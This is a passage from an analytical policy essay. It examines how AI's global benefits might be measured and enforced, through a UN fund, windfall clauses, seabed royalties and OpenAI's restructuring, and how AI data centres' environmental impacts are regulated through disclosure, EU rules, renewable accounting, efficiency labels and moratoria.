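Counting chips understates how much resources depend on one another. A country with a new computing centre still needs engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Measuring access can be just as misleading. In January 2025 most countries could use ChatGPT, but a year's subscription to its better models, at $20 a month, came to at least 20% of the average annual income in a low-income country. Money is the most flexible option because recipients can spend it on things other than AI.

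People have three main motives for sharing AI's benefits, and each implies a different test. Those who want economic development would look at incomes, health and schooling. Those who want technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to build and regulate technology on its own terms, would ask whether the country could manage if its foreign supplier left. A government pursuing its own geopolitical interests might count allies won or safety agreements signed. The US Export-Import Bank financed nearly $8 million of foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Such financing could do well on the first and third tests while making the buyer more dependent on its foreign supplier.

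The geopolitical motive is not necessarily bad for recipients. A leading state might share AI in return for a promise to follow safety standards, which could protect everyone. But it could also restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. The recipient would be better off than under the restriction, but worse off than if nobody had imposed it, because it would have made concessions to get something it would have had anyway. An authority that used the restricted world as its baseline would count only the improvement and mistake this coercion for generosity.

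A company could claim credit for public benefits that ordinary competition would have produced anyway. By 2024, for example, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model without any benefit-sharing scheme. A good test should therefore count only the additional benefit.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* recommends starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications in areas such as health and farming. This seems sensible, since infrastructure such as fibre-optic cable is hard to use as a weapon and remains useful even if the AI works less well than hoped. This approach would do less for countries that want to build their own powerful AI, where sharing is most contentious.

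### The proposed global fund for AI

In 2024, the UN's expert advisory body suggested a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments did not create one, but they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), contains something close to an official threshold.

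The Secretary-General sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. A tier 0 country typically has unreliable internet and electricity, little computing power and few trained people. To reach tier 1, it needs a "minimum irreducible capacity" in computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models, along with a national strategy and an AI centre. The proposed fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries reach tier 1 within two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide its operations. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and payments would depend on results.

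This design has most of the parts of a usable test, but it measures countries instead of people. A government could reach tier 1 with a data centre and a training programme in the capital while rural districts stayed offline. Some of the requirements can also be met with little more than a document. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, but a consultant can write one in a few months. The Secretary-General's report also calls for institutions to carry out the strategy, and these are harder to produce just for show.

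A poor country that missed its targets could lose its grant, while a rich country or company would face no penalty for contributing nothing. That may be unavoidable in a voluntary fund, but it means the fund can test only whether recipients spend money well, not whether AI developers benefit the world.

One funding proposal is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need to process $6 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower rate. The amount raised would therefore depend heavily on which transactions count and which platforms volunteer.

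In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund in a speech in New Delhi. He said AI's future cannot be left to "the whims of a few billionaires," according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In the United Nations transcript, he describes the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The milestone marked "completed" in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* tracker is the delivery of the financing report, a much smaller achievement than raising the money.

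Smaller schemes have gone further. A UN-backed network for building AI skills and capacity began in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Fudan hosts the Chinese member, so it is not a neutral source. The members plan to develop courses and widen access to open computing and data. In October, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026).

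### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) offers an illustrative payment schedule that works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies to a slice of the company's annual pre-tax profit, and the size of each slice depends on world economic output.

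If world output is $120 trillion, which is a round assumption, companies with profits of $300 billion and $3 trillion would owe:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Owed on $300 billion | Owed on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1% (first $120 billion)** | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| **0.1% to 1% (next $1.08 trillion)** | 1% | $1.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| **1% to 10% (next $10.8 trillion)** | 20% | $0 | $360 billion |
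| **Above 10%** | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$1.8 billion** | **$370.8 billion** |

The smaller company gives away 0.6% of its profit and the larger one about 12%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket. They included the 1% bracket partly to get a company used to paying and to give a court evidence that the company meant to be bound.

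The schedule specifies exactly who pays and how much, but the total owed depends as much on how concentrated profits are as on how large they are. A single company with a profit of $5.4 trillion would owe about $851 billion. If five companies split the same profit equally, they would owe $48 billion in total. Competition might pass more of the gains on to customers, so a lower payment could be reasonable, but people who cannot afford to buy the companies' products would lose most of the fund.

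Companies could also try to avoid the higher brackets by moving profits to affiliates or spending heavily on things they don't need. O'Keefe and colleagues would require accounts that cover the whole corporate group. They also consider basing payments on the company's stock market value, which managers have less reason to understate, though a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

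The clause doesn't specify who receives the money. Dividing $370.8 billion equally among 8 billion people would give each about $46. Dividing it among only the poorest tenth would give each more than $460, or about five months' income for someone living on $3 a day. A fund could instead pay for vaccines or compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares or shares in proportion to population, and whether poorer states should come first, but leave the answers to further debate.

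Signing the clause is voluntary, and directors of American companies must look after the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may lawfully sign because the large payments are unlikely to fall due, while the goodwill is valuable now. That defence gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, so directors may find the clause hardest to justify when the public has most reason to want it.

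### The deep seabed

Treaty law already sets a benefit requirement for the deep seabed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction "the Area". Nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of it. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", so no state may own them. Article 140 requires activities there to be for "the benefit of mankind as a whole", with particular consideration for developing countries. It also requires the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the Convention's parties, to arrange a fair division of the financial benefits.

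This is much stronger than the UN's language on AI because it names a population, forbids ownership and assigns the work to an institution. But states still had to put a number on "benefit", and they have struggled for more than forty years to agree on one.

The 1982 text did contain a formula, under which a mining company could choose to pay 5% of the value of the processed metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the Convention's mining terms, and a 1994 agreement replaced the formula with a requirement that payments be fair to both sides and within the range that miners pay on land. A later proposal would set the royalty at 2% for the first five years and 6% afterwards. African governments criticised these rates as far too low.

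A mine that produces $2 billion worth of metal a year would pay $100 million a year at first and $240 million later under the 1982 option. Under the 2% and 6% proposal, it would pay $40 million and then $120 million. An equal split of $120 million would give each of the Authority's roughly 170 members about $700,000, or each person alive one and a half cents. The Authority's finance committee has therefore considered putting the money into a common fund instead of distributing it.

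The members finished their July 2025 meetings without agreeing on mining regulations, and had still not set a royalty rate at the start of 2026. Commercial mining had not started in the Area, so mankind had received no royalties from it.

The United States, which never joined the Convention, has been preparing to license mining on its own. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its US subsidiary. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, adopted a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. Congress originally paired the 1980 law with a tax of about 0.75% of the metal's value, meant for a trust fund to be shared with other countries, but the tax expired after ten years. In his order, Trump asked officials only to report on whether a mechanism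 for sharing benefits internationally is feasible.

The Authority cannot cancel an American permit. It can review its own exploration contracts, which gives it some leverage over a company that also works through its members, as The Metals Company does through Nauru and Tonga. The Convention also bars its parties from recognising rights to minerals taken outside the system. The Metals Company has worked with a smelter in Japan, which is a party, so Japan could make American-licensed nodules much harder to process, though it is unclear whether it would do that to an ally.

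An AI treaty with the same wording would face the same problem. It would also be harder to impose. States declared the seabed common heritage before anyone was mining it, but AI companies already own their models, chips and data centres, mostly in a country that rejects global governance of AI. A benefit rule could still affect them if other countries controlled something they needed, such as access to customers or chip-making equipment, and were willing to withhold it.

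### OpenAI's mission as a legal purpose

OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to humanity. Its 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and the first principle it lists is "broadly distributed benefits". OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it created a business to raise money in 2019, it in effect adopted its own windfall clause. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. For first-round investors the cap was 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million and whose stake grew to $3 billion would have kept $1 billion, and the non-profit would have received the other $2 billion.

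OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation may become extremely rich, and it announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. But if profits are extremely large, the case the cap was designed for, investors will keep much more than the old rules allowed.

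The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, so they could have challenged the change. They let it proceed on conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation appoints those directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

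These constraints are real, and officials can go to court to enforce them, but they mostly concern safety and control. The conditions do not specify how many people must benefit from OpenAI's products, compared with what baseline, or by when. An attorney general could show much more easily that OpenAI had ignored its safety committee than that it had failed to benefit humanity.

Other people have even less power to enforce the mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its purpose, but they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a teacher in Malawi who thinks OpenAI has neglected her interests cannot sue. The foundation holds enough shares to sue, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly all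 of its directors also sat on the company's board.

Elon Musk took a different approach by suing as a donor in 2024. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it money in its early years, and he now owns a competitor. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Even if Musk had won, the case would have established what OpenAI owed because of his donations, not what it owes to the public, most of whom have never donated.

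The attorneys general of Delaware and California are therefore the main outsiders who can enforce the mission. They are elected by the voters of two states that together have about 40 million residents, or half a percent of the world's population. Both may do the job conscientiously, but neither would lose an election for neglecting the interests of people in other countries, such as Malawi.

### Who should decide what counts as a benefit?

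Experts are well suited to measuring public benefit because they can design a fair comparison, check whether exam scores are a valid measure and spot a misleading average. But they have no special authority to decide whether a year of schooling matters more than a cheaper medicine, or how much a company must do. UN News (2026) describes the role of the UN's panel as scientific and not regulatory, which is an appropriate limit.

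States can make and enforce rules, and nobody else can easily set a threshold that binds a company. But a government may count a contract for its own ministry as a benefit to its people. Voting by state also gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Voting by population would solve that but give India and China together more than a third of the votes.

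Courts are good at deciding whether somebody kept a specific promise, but they would struggle to apply "benefit all of humanity" by itself. Musk's case also shows how easily a lawsuit can be decided on another issue. Under the sample test, though, a judge could readily decide whether the examiners were independent and whether the company owed the $120 million.

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery are given time and expert advice to reach a recommendation. In 2021 a Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. Such an assembly could consider whether children or the sick should come first, and its members would have no contracts at stake. But 100 people cannot represent every group well, the organisers choose the experts and frame the questions, and no government has to follow the assembly's recommendations.

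Different bodies can share the work. For the tutoring service, an assembly in the countries concerned could help choose the goals, governments could adopt a threshold, experts could measure the results and a court could hear disputes. The company should do none of these jobs, although it will have useful evidence. The most important choice is probably which people to count, because whoever makes it can decide the result before anyone measures anything. Intended beneficiaries should therefore have a say at that stage, or they may receive a service that passes every test but that they never wanted.

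### Does "benefit for all" justify whatever its user wants?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, adapting a remark by the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, wrote that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. His suspicion is reasonable, even though he was a Nazi with his own reasons to dislike universal ideals. Nobody can speak for all of humanity, and anyone who opposes "humanity's" interests sounds monstrous. Both a company that wants to build AI faster and a critic who wants a ban can claim to serve those interests.

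The history of OpenAI's cap on investors' returns strengthens the objection. OpenAI appealed to the same mission when it introduced the cap and when it removed it, arguing the second time that a better-funded company would achieve more. Both arguments might be sincere, and the second might be correct, but the mission did not determine the choice if it can support either decision.

The best reply is that people can misuse the phrase only while it remains vague. Once an office has fixed the population, baseline and threshold, a company can fail the test and lose its deposit, whatever it has claimed about its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the test easier to apply by requiring material benefit. An authority can check whether pupils learned more, but it can hardly check whether they had an "opportunity" to. The appeal to everyone also gives outsiders an argument they would otherwise lack.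 When African governments complained about the proposed seabed royalty, they could point to a treaty that requires mining to benefit mankind and ask why mankind's share was so small.

This reply works for tests set before the results are known. It does not help when companies and governments use "global benefit" to describe plans they have already made, as they mostly do now. A licensing office could therefore require an applicant that cites global benefit to state in advance what result would show that it had failed, and what it would then give up. An applicant that refuses could still apply, but the office should give its promise of benefit no weight.

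## How could environmental responsibility become enforceable rules?

Governments can act on environmental responsibility in many ways, from asking companies for figures to banning new data centres. The stronger measures depend on the weaker ones, because an authority cannot charge for water or cap emissions that nobody has measured. Most environmental rules written for AI or data centres still only require companies to report.

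### Voluntary disclosure and the UN's transparency initiative

At London Climate Action Week in June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. He asked major AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems, and to commit to running all their data centres on renewable electricity by 2030. According to United Nations University, the aim is to produce figures that people can compare across companies. The UN cannot inspect a data centre or fine its owner, so researchers, journalists and investors have to do any checking.

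The renewable commitment would demand far more of companies than disclosure would. *‘It is time to come clean’* (St. John, 2026) reports that data centres get about 30% of their electricity from coal, 27% from renewables, 26% from gas and 15% from nuclear power. Companies would have to nearly quadruple the renewable share in about four years while their total electricity use grows. Nuclear power would not count, although Amazon and Google plan to use it. The Straits Times (2026), in *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs*, adds that many companies are turning to gas for new projects.

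The largest companies generally say they support transparency. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* reports that Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, said before Guterres's appeal that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint. She wanted "one holistic interoperable standard". Yet Amazon does not publish how much electricity it uses. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranks Meta first for transparency, then Google and Microsoft roughly level, and Amazon last.

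Microsoft, Google and Meta each leave out something different. Microsoft has begun to publish water and power figures for individual sites. Google gives no company-wide figure for water efficiency, arguing that an average would hide how it handles local risks. Only Meta reports the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, which de Vries-Gao puts at about 24 times what its data centres use directly. Voluntary disclosure can therefore make a company look worse for reporting more, since someone who compared Meta's full total with another company's on-site figure could wrongly conclude that Meta used much more water.

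Publishing their electricity and water use should cost operators little, since they already meter both. Companies seem to worry more about what rivals and shareholders would learn. They can also reasonably dispute how far their responsibility extends. The water researcher Peter Gleick told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold them accountable for water used at power stations, though he thinks the question is legitimate and would push them towards renewable sources that need less water.

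### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose some energy information, but only to officials. This applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Many small developers are exempt, but none of the largest, because the exemption covers only free, open-source models that do not pose a systemic risk. To qualify, developers must also publish the weights and other key information.

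The documentation must state the computation and time used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The developer does not have to report water use, land use, carbon emissions or the manufacture of its chips.

Officials must keep the information they receive from developers confidential. Developers must also give information to companies that build products on their models, but the required items, listed in Annex XII of the EU AI Act, do not include energy use. Neither a hospital choosing between two models nor a journalist can therefore rely on the Act to find out which one uses less electricity.

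It is less clear whether the duty covers the use of a model as well as its training. The phrase "energy consumption of the model" could include both, but the computing resources that the annex lists are those used for training. On the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report the energy used in training. For use, they report only how much computation the model needs on a benchmark task. A developer can therefore comply without reporting how much electricity it uses to serve customers, which may be most of the electricity AI uses.

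These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could fine a developer for missing or false documentation, but a developer that accurately reported a very high figure would comply with the Act.

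The Commission may also set methods for measuring energy use, so that figures are comparable and officials can verify them. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that standards bodies have not yet delivered the standards the Commission requested, so the detailed requirements are still undefined. For now, one developer might count only its final training run while another also includes failed runs.

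### Are existing EU rules unsuited to sustainable AI?

Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, argues that EU law does not correct the market failures behind AI's environmental harm. He says the AI Act largely neglects the energy that models consume in use and leaves environmental codes of conduct voluntary. A separate directive requires large companies to report on sustainability, but he doubts that anyone will enforce it well. Another requires them to look for environmental harm in their supply chains, but the EU has postponed it. For data centres, he describes a voluntary code on energy efficiency and assessments of one new site at a time.

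His account of the AI Act is accurate. He is too harsh on the reporting directive when he writes that it imposes no sanctions, because EU accounting law requires member states to set penalties. More importantly, he omits the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which since 2023 has required data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report publicly, as the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards EU data centres* explains. This duty applies to both existing and new sites, and it covers the electricity data centres consume when people use AI.

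Even so, the reporting scheme gives outsiders limited information. Operators may withhold trade secrets, and the online dashboard described in the European Commission's *Energy performance data centres* shows only combined figures, not those for individual data centres. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that the reporting requirements have already caused difficulties, mostly because some figures are confidential or commercially sensitive.

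Le Goff's main conclusion still holds. The EU now collects much better data than he suggests, but these laws do not limit how much electricity or water an AI system may use.

### Common measurement standards

Some researchers measure the power that an AI model's hardware draws, while others calculate it from the number of operations. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that the results can differ substantially, so even two honest companies can report very different figures for the same model. Without a common standard, a company can also pick whichever method gives the lowest number.

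Hugging Face's AI Energy Score averages the energy a model uses over a thousand requests. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *Towards Sustainability Model Cards*, note that it omits training, carbon and water. They propose a standard file for each model that lists all of these, along with the hardware, its location and its sources of electricity. A buyer's software could then compare models automatically. But the developer fills in the file, and the checking software checks only the format of the entries, so it would accept a false figure in the correct units.

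Scores based on single requests also don't show how much energy an agent uses for a task, since it may call a model many times to finish one. If a request uses 0.3 watt-hours and an agent makes 200 of them, the task uses 60 watt-hours. An accurate score for one request would be of little help to anyone paying for the whole task. Bahi and colleagues are right that a standard for AI has to cover whole tasks, though they made no measurements of their own.

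### When is a data centre "100% renewable"?

A data centre can buy as much clean electricity as it uses over a year and still run on gas every night. Suppose it draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner buys the same amount from a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours a day. For the other 16 hours, the data centre uses 1,600 megawatt-hours from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Those plants emit 640 tonnes a day to supply it, or about 234,000 tonnes a year.

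What the owner reports depends on the accounting method. A location-based figure multiplies the site's electricity by the average carbon intensity of the local grid, whatever contracts the owner has signed. A market-based figure uses the emissions of the power the owner has contracted to buy. Companies usually match purchases with use over a whole year, but they could match them hour by hour. If the local grid averages 300 grams over the year, the results are:

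| Method | Share counted as clean | Reported emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Market-based, annual matching** | 100% | 0 |
| **Market-based, hourly matching** | 33% | 234,000 |
| **Location-based** | Contracts not counted | 263,000 |

Annual matching can still be accurate. In the daytime, the solar farm produces 200 megawatts more than the data centre needs, and the surplus goes to other customers. If the surplus replaces gas power, it avoids as much carbon dioxide as the data centre causes at night, and zero is a fair estimate of the owner's overall effect. If the grid already has more solar power at noon than it can use, the surplus avoids almost no carbon dioxide. Annual matching therefore becomes less reliable as more solar farms join the grid.

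Hourly matching costs more. To run the data centre on solar power all night, the owner in the example would need batteries that hold at least 1,600 megawatt-hours. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, they would cost $320 million, and cloudy weeks would require more storage. Spending the same money on solar farms in a country that burns coal might avoid more emissions. This is a good reason to report avoided emissions separately, but those solar farms would not make the data centre's own night-time power clean.

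The most influential rules come from the GHG Protocol, a private standard-setter. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) notes that a growing number of compulsory disclosure laws build on the Protocol's methods. The Protocol has proposed that companies match clean power to their electricity use hour by hour, and that the power come from somewhere that could plausibly supply the site. A data centre in Virginia could then no longer rely on certificates from a wind farm in Texas.

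Companies strongly opposed the change. Of 909 respondents to the question on hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, and only 12% of companies were in favour, according to One Stop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026). Some companies may have practical reasons, such as lacking hourly data, but many would also lose the right to report a flattering number. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard the rule would be to adopt than of its accuracy. Trellis' *Update GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that the next draft, which will combine the GHG Protocol's rules with an ISO standard, is due in the second quarter of 2027.

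Others are already moving towards hourly figures. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate goals, will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). It will not require them to close any gap. Google tracks its clean power with certificates that record the hour of generation, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

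Better matching would still cover only electricity. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that Amazon's emissions rose even though it had matched its energy use. A company can buy clean power for every server and still add emissions by pouring concrete, buying chips and running delivery vans.

### Impact assessment before construction

An environmental impact assessment estimates a project's emissions, water use, noise and other effects before an authority decides whether to permit it. EU countries already use these assessments for data centres. The main costs come from expert studies and delay, and they are small compared with the price of a large data centre unless the delay is long. Officials can usually still approve a harmful project after an assessment, but it is harder for them to claim later that they did not know about the harm.

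Developers often supply the data and pay the consultants, so they have an incentive to understate the harm. They can also split a large project into phases that each look modest. Le Goff identifies a more basic weakness, which is that an assessment of one site misses the combined effect of many. Suppose a river can spare 10 million litres of water a day, and six data centres each want 2 million. Each would pass its own assessment, but together they would take 12 million.

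New York is trying to avoid this problem by assessing the industry as a whole. Its governor has ordered a general study of data centres' environmental effects (ECOS, *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*). Şimşek, in *Information is Physical*, suggests also assessing AI systems themselves before companies deploy them. This would cover effects that building permits don't, but developers can rarely predict whether a new product will have a million users or a billion. An authority would probably have to repeat the assessment once it had real usage figures.

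### Efficiency and clean-power requirements

An authority can also set a standard that every data centre must meet. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for data centres opening from July 2026. It also required operators to cover all their electricity use with renewable power from 2027. But it let them do this on a balance-sheet basis, so a site like the one in the solar example could comply while burning gas at night.

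The EU is starting with labels. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a revised draft rule, published by the Commission in July 2026, that would grade data centres from A to G for energy and water efficiency. An A for energy would require a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15 or less, and a site above 1.90 would get a G. For water, sites would get an A for using no more than 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing and a G for using more than 1 litre. The label would be public and compulsory for sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except those that support defence or civil protection. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, unless member states or the European Parliament block the rule.

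Small differences in definition can change a site's grade. An earlier draft counted only drinking water, but the July version counts all fresh water. A site that uses 0.05 litres of drinking water and 0.9 litres of river water per kilowatt-hour would have earned an A under the earlier draft but would get one of the lowest grades under the July version.

Grading sites by PUE can also reward the wrong thing, because PUE measures only how much power goes to cooling and other overheads relative to computing. Suppose a site uses 100 units of electricity for computing and 20 for everything else, giving it a PUE of 1.2. If new chips do the same work with 50 units and the overheads fall to 15, the site uses 65 units instead of 120, but its PUE rises to 1.3 and its grade may fall. PUE also doesn't account for how the electricity is generated, so a site that runs entirely on coal can get an A.

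The draft label therefore shows energy sources separately, but governments disagreed about what counts as clean. *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026) reported that a dispute over nuclear power had held up the scheme in June. The July draft gives nuclear power its own indicators. It also includes one indicator for renewable power without time matching, and a stricter one for time-matched power from new plants. Buyers can choose which indicator to rely on, though many will probably look only at the label's letter grade.

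The draft sets no minimum level of performance, so a poor grade would not close a data centre, and it leaves auditing to a review due by the end of 2028. According to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026), the Commission plans to develop minimum standards for new and existing sites, and a study of whether they are needed is due by 2027. Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) explains that a planned Cloud and AI Development Act would also offer efficient data centres simpler permits and possibly state aid, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity in five to seven years.

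Efficiency standards cannot limit total electricity use while data centre capacity grows this fast. The Irish Times puts EU capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2025 and 28 gigawatts by 2030. If every site used 20% less electricity per unit of capacity, total use would still nearly double.

### Charges on emissions and water

A charge on environmental harm lets companies decide how to reduce it. In the EU, power stations that burn fossil fuels must buy emission allowances, and data centres pay part of the cost through their electricity bills. An authority needs only reliable meters to collect a charge, but the charge has to be high enough to change what companies do.

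The site in the earlier example, which is the size of Colossus 2, would need about 8 billion litres of cooling water a year. At $2 per thousand litres, its owner would pay $16 million a year. If a cooling system that uses almost no water raised the site's electricity use by 5%, and electricity cost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, switching to it would cost about $35 million a year, so the owner would pay the water charge instead. The authority would have to charge about $4.40 per thousand litres for the switch to pay for itself, and it might reasonably charge that only in dry months.

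The switch would also add about 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Axios reports that companies are increasingly making this trade. An authority that charges for water but not for emissions encourages them to make it even in places with plenty of rain.

Data centre owners can avoid a charge by drilling a private well or generating power on site, unless the authority meters those too. They may also ask for tax breaks that cancel it out. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that the state's plans include making large developers contribute to grid upgrades and reconsidering their tax incentives. Ending a tax break makes a data centre more expensive but, unlike a charge on emissions or water, gives the owner no reason to build a cleaner one.

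### New York's moratorium

Caps and moratoria are the strongest measures, because a company cannot pay to avoid them. A cap limits total emissions, electricity use or water use, while a moratorium temporarily stops new projects. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for sites able to use 50 megawatts or more.

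The pause exempts local permits, applications that were already complete, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It also does not apply to existing data centres. A broader bill that New York's legislature passed in June would impose requirements on those too, Facilities Dive reports, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued her order.

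Officials describe the pause as lasting up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes its environmental study. That gives opponents of data centres a reason to want the study to take longer.

The 50-megawatt threshold is the easiest part to evade. A company could build three separate 45-megawatt data centres, which together would use far more power than one site at the limit. CNHI, a news publisher, quotes a critic who wants the state to strengthen its rules for sites between 5 and 50 megawatts.

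### The US ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side favouring data centres won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

The data centre measures varied a good deal. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Ohio had 21 of them. Four Ohio communities banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them outright. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million, so it would also apply to other large projects, such as a steelworks. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only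 advisory, so officials may ignore them.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters opposed data centre development. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that residents mentioned utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Others objected to air pollution and strain on water supplies.

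These results do not represent the whole country, because people are more likely to force a vote where a project has already angered them. Most of the measures were also in small and rural communities, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*. But opposition extends beyond those places. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

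### The case for and against moratoria

The best argument for a moratorium is that data centres and the power stations built for them last for decades. A state that writes its rules after construction may have to impose them on owners who hadn't planned for them, or exempt those owners. A pause also gives communities bargaining power. Mahoney connects the votes to Black-led campaigns in Memphis against pollution from xAI's data centre, where residents wanted protection from the fumes and a say in whether companies could build such facilities near them.

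Opponents of data centre moratoriums answer that communities lose jobs and tax revenue. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the projects stopped in New York at $10 billion. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Technology companies add that such bans would help China in the AI race. That claim is weak for a single town or for New York, which has not attracted the largest data centres, but it would be stronger if most states imposed bans.

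A moratorium also blocks clean and polluting projects alike. It stops a new data centre that would run on wind power and recycled water, while an old coal-powered one keeps running and faces less competition. If the blocked project moves to another state, its emissions move with it and may rise. So a moratorium protects a river or a neighbourhood much better than it protects the climate.

This matches what Hochul seems to have wanted. ABC News reports that she had weakened New York's greenhouse gas goals earlier in the year, citing energy costs, which suggests that she cared more about utility bills and local resources than about emissions. Her order would be easier to defend if it had a firm end date, because a pause for writing rules is hard to justify once the state has had time to write them.

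### Which rules need agreement between states?

A national or local government can adopt most of these instruments without asking anyone abroad:

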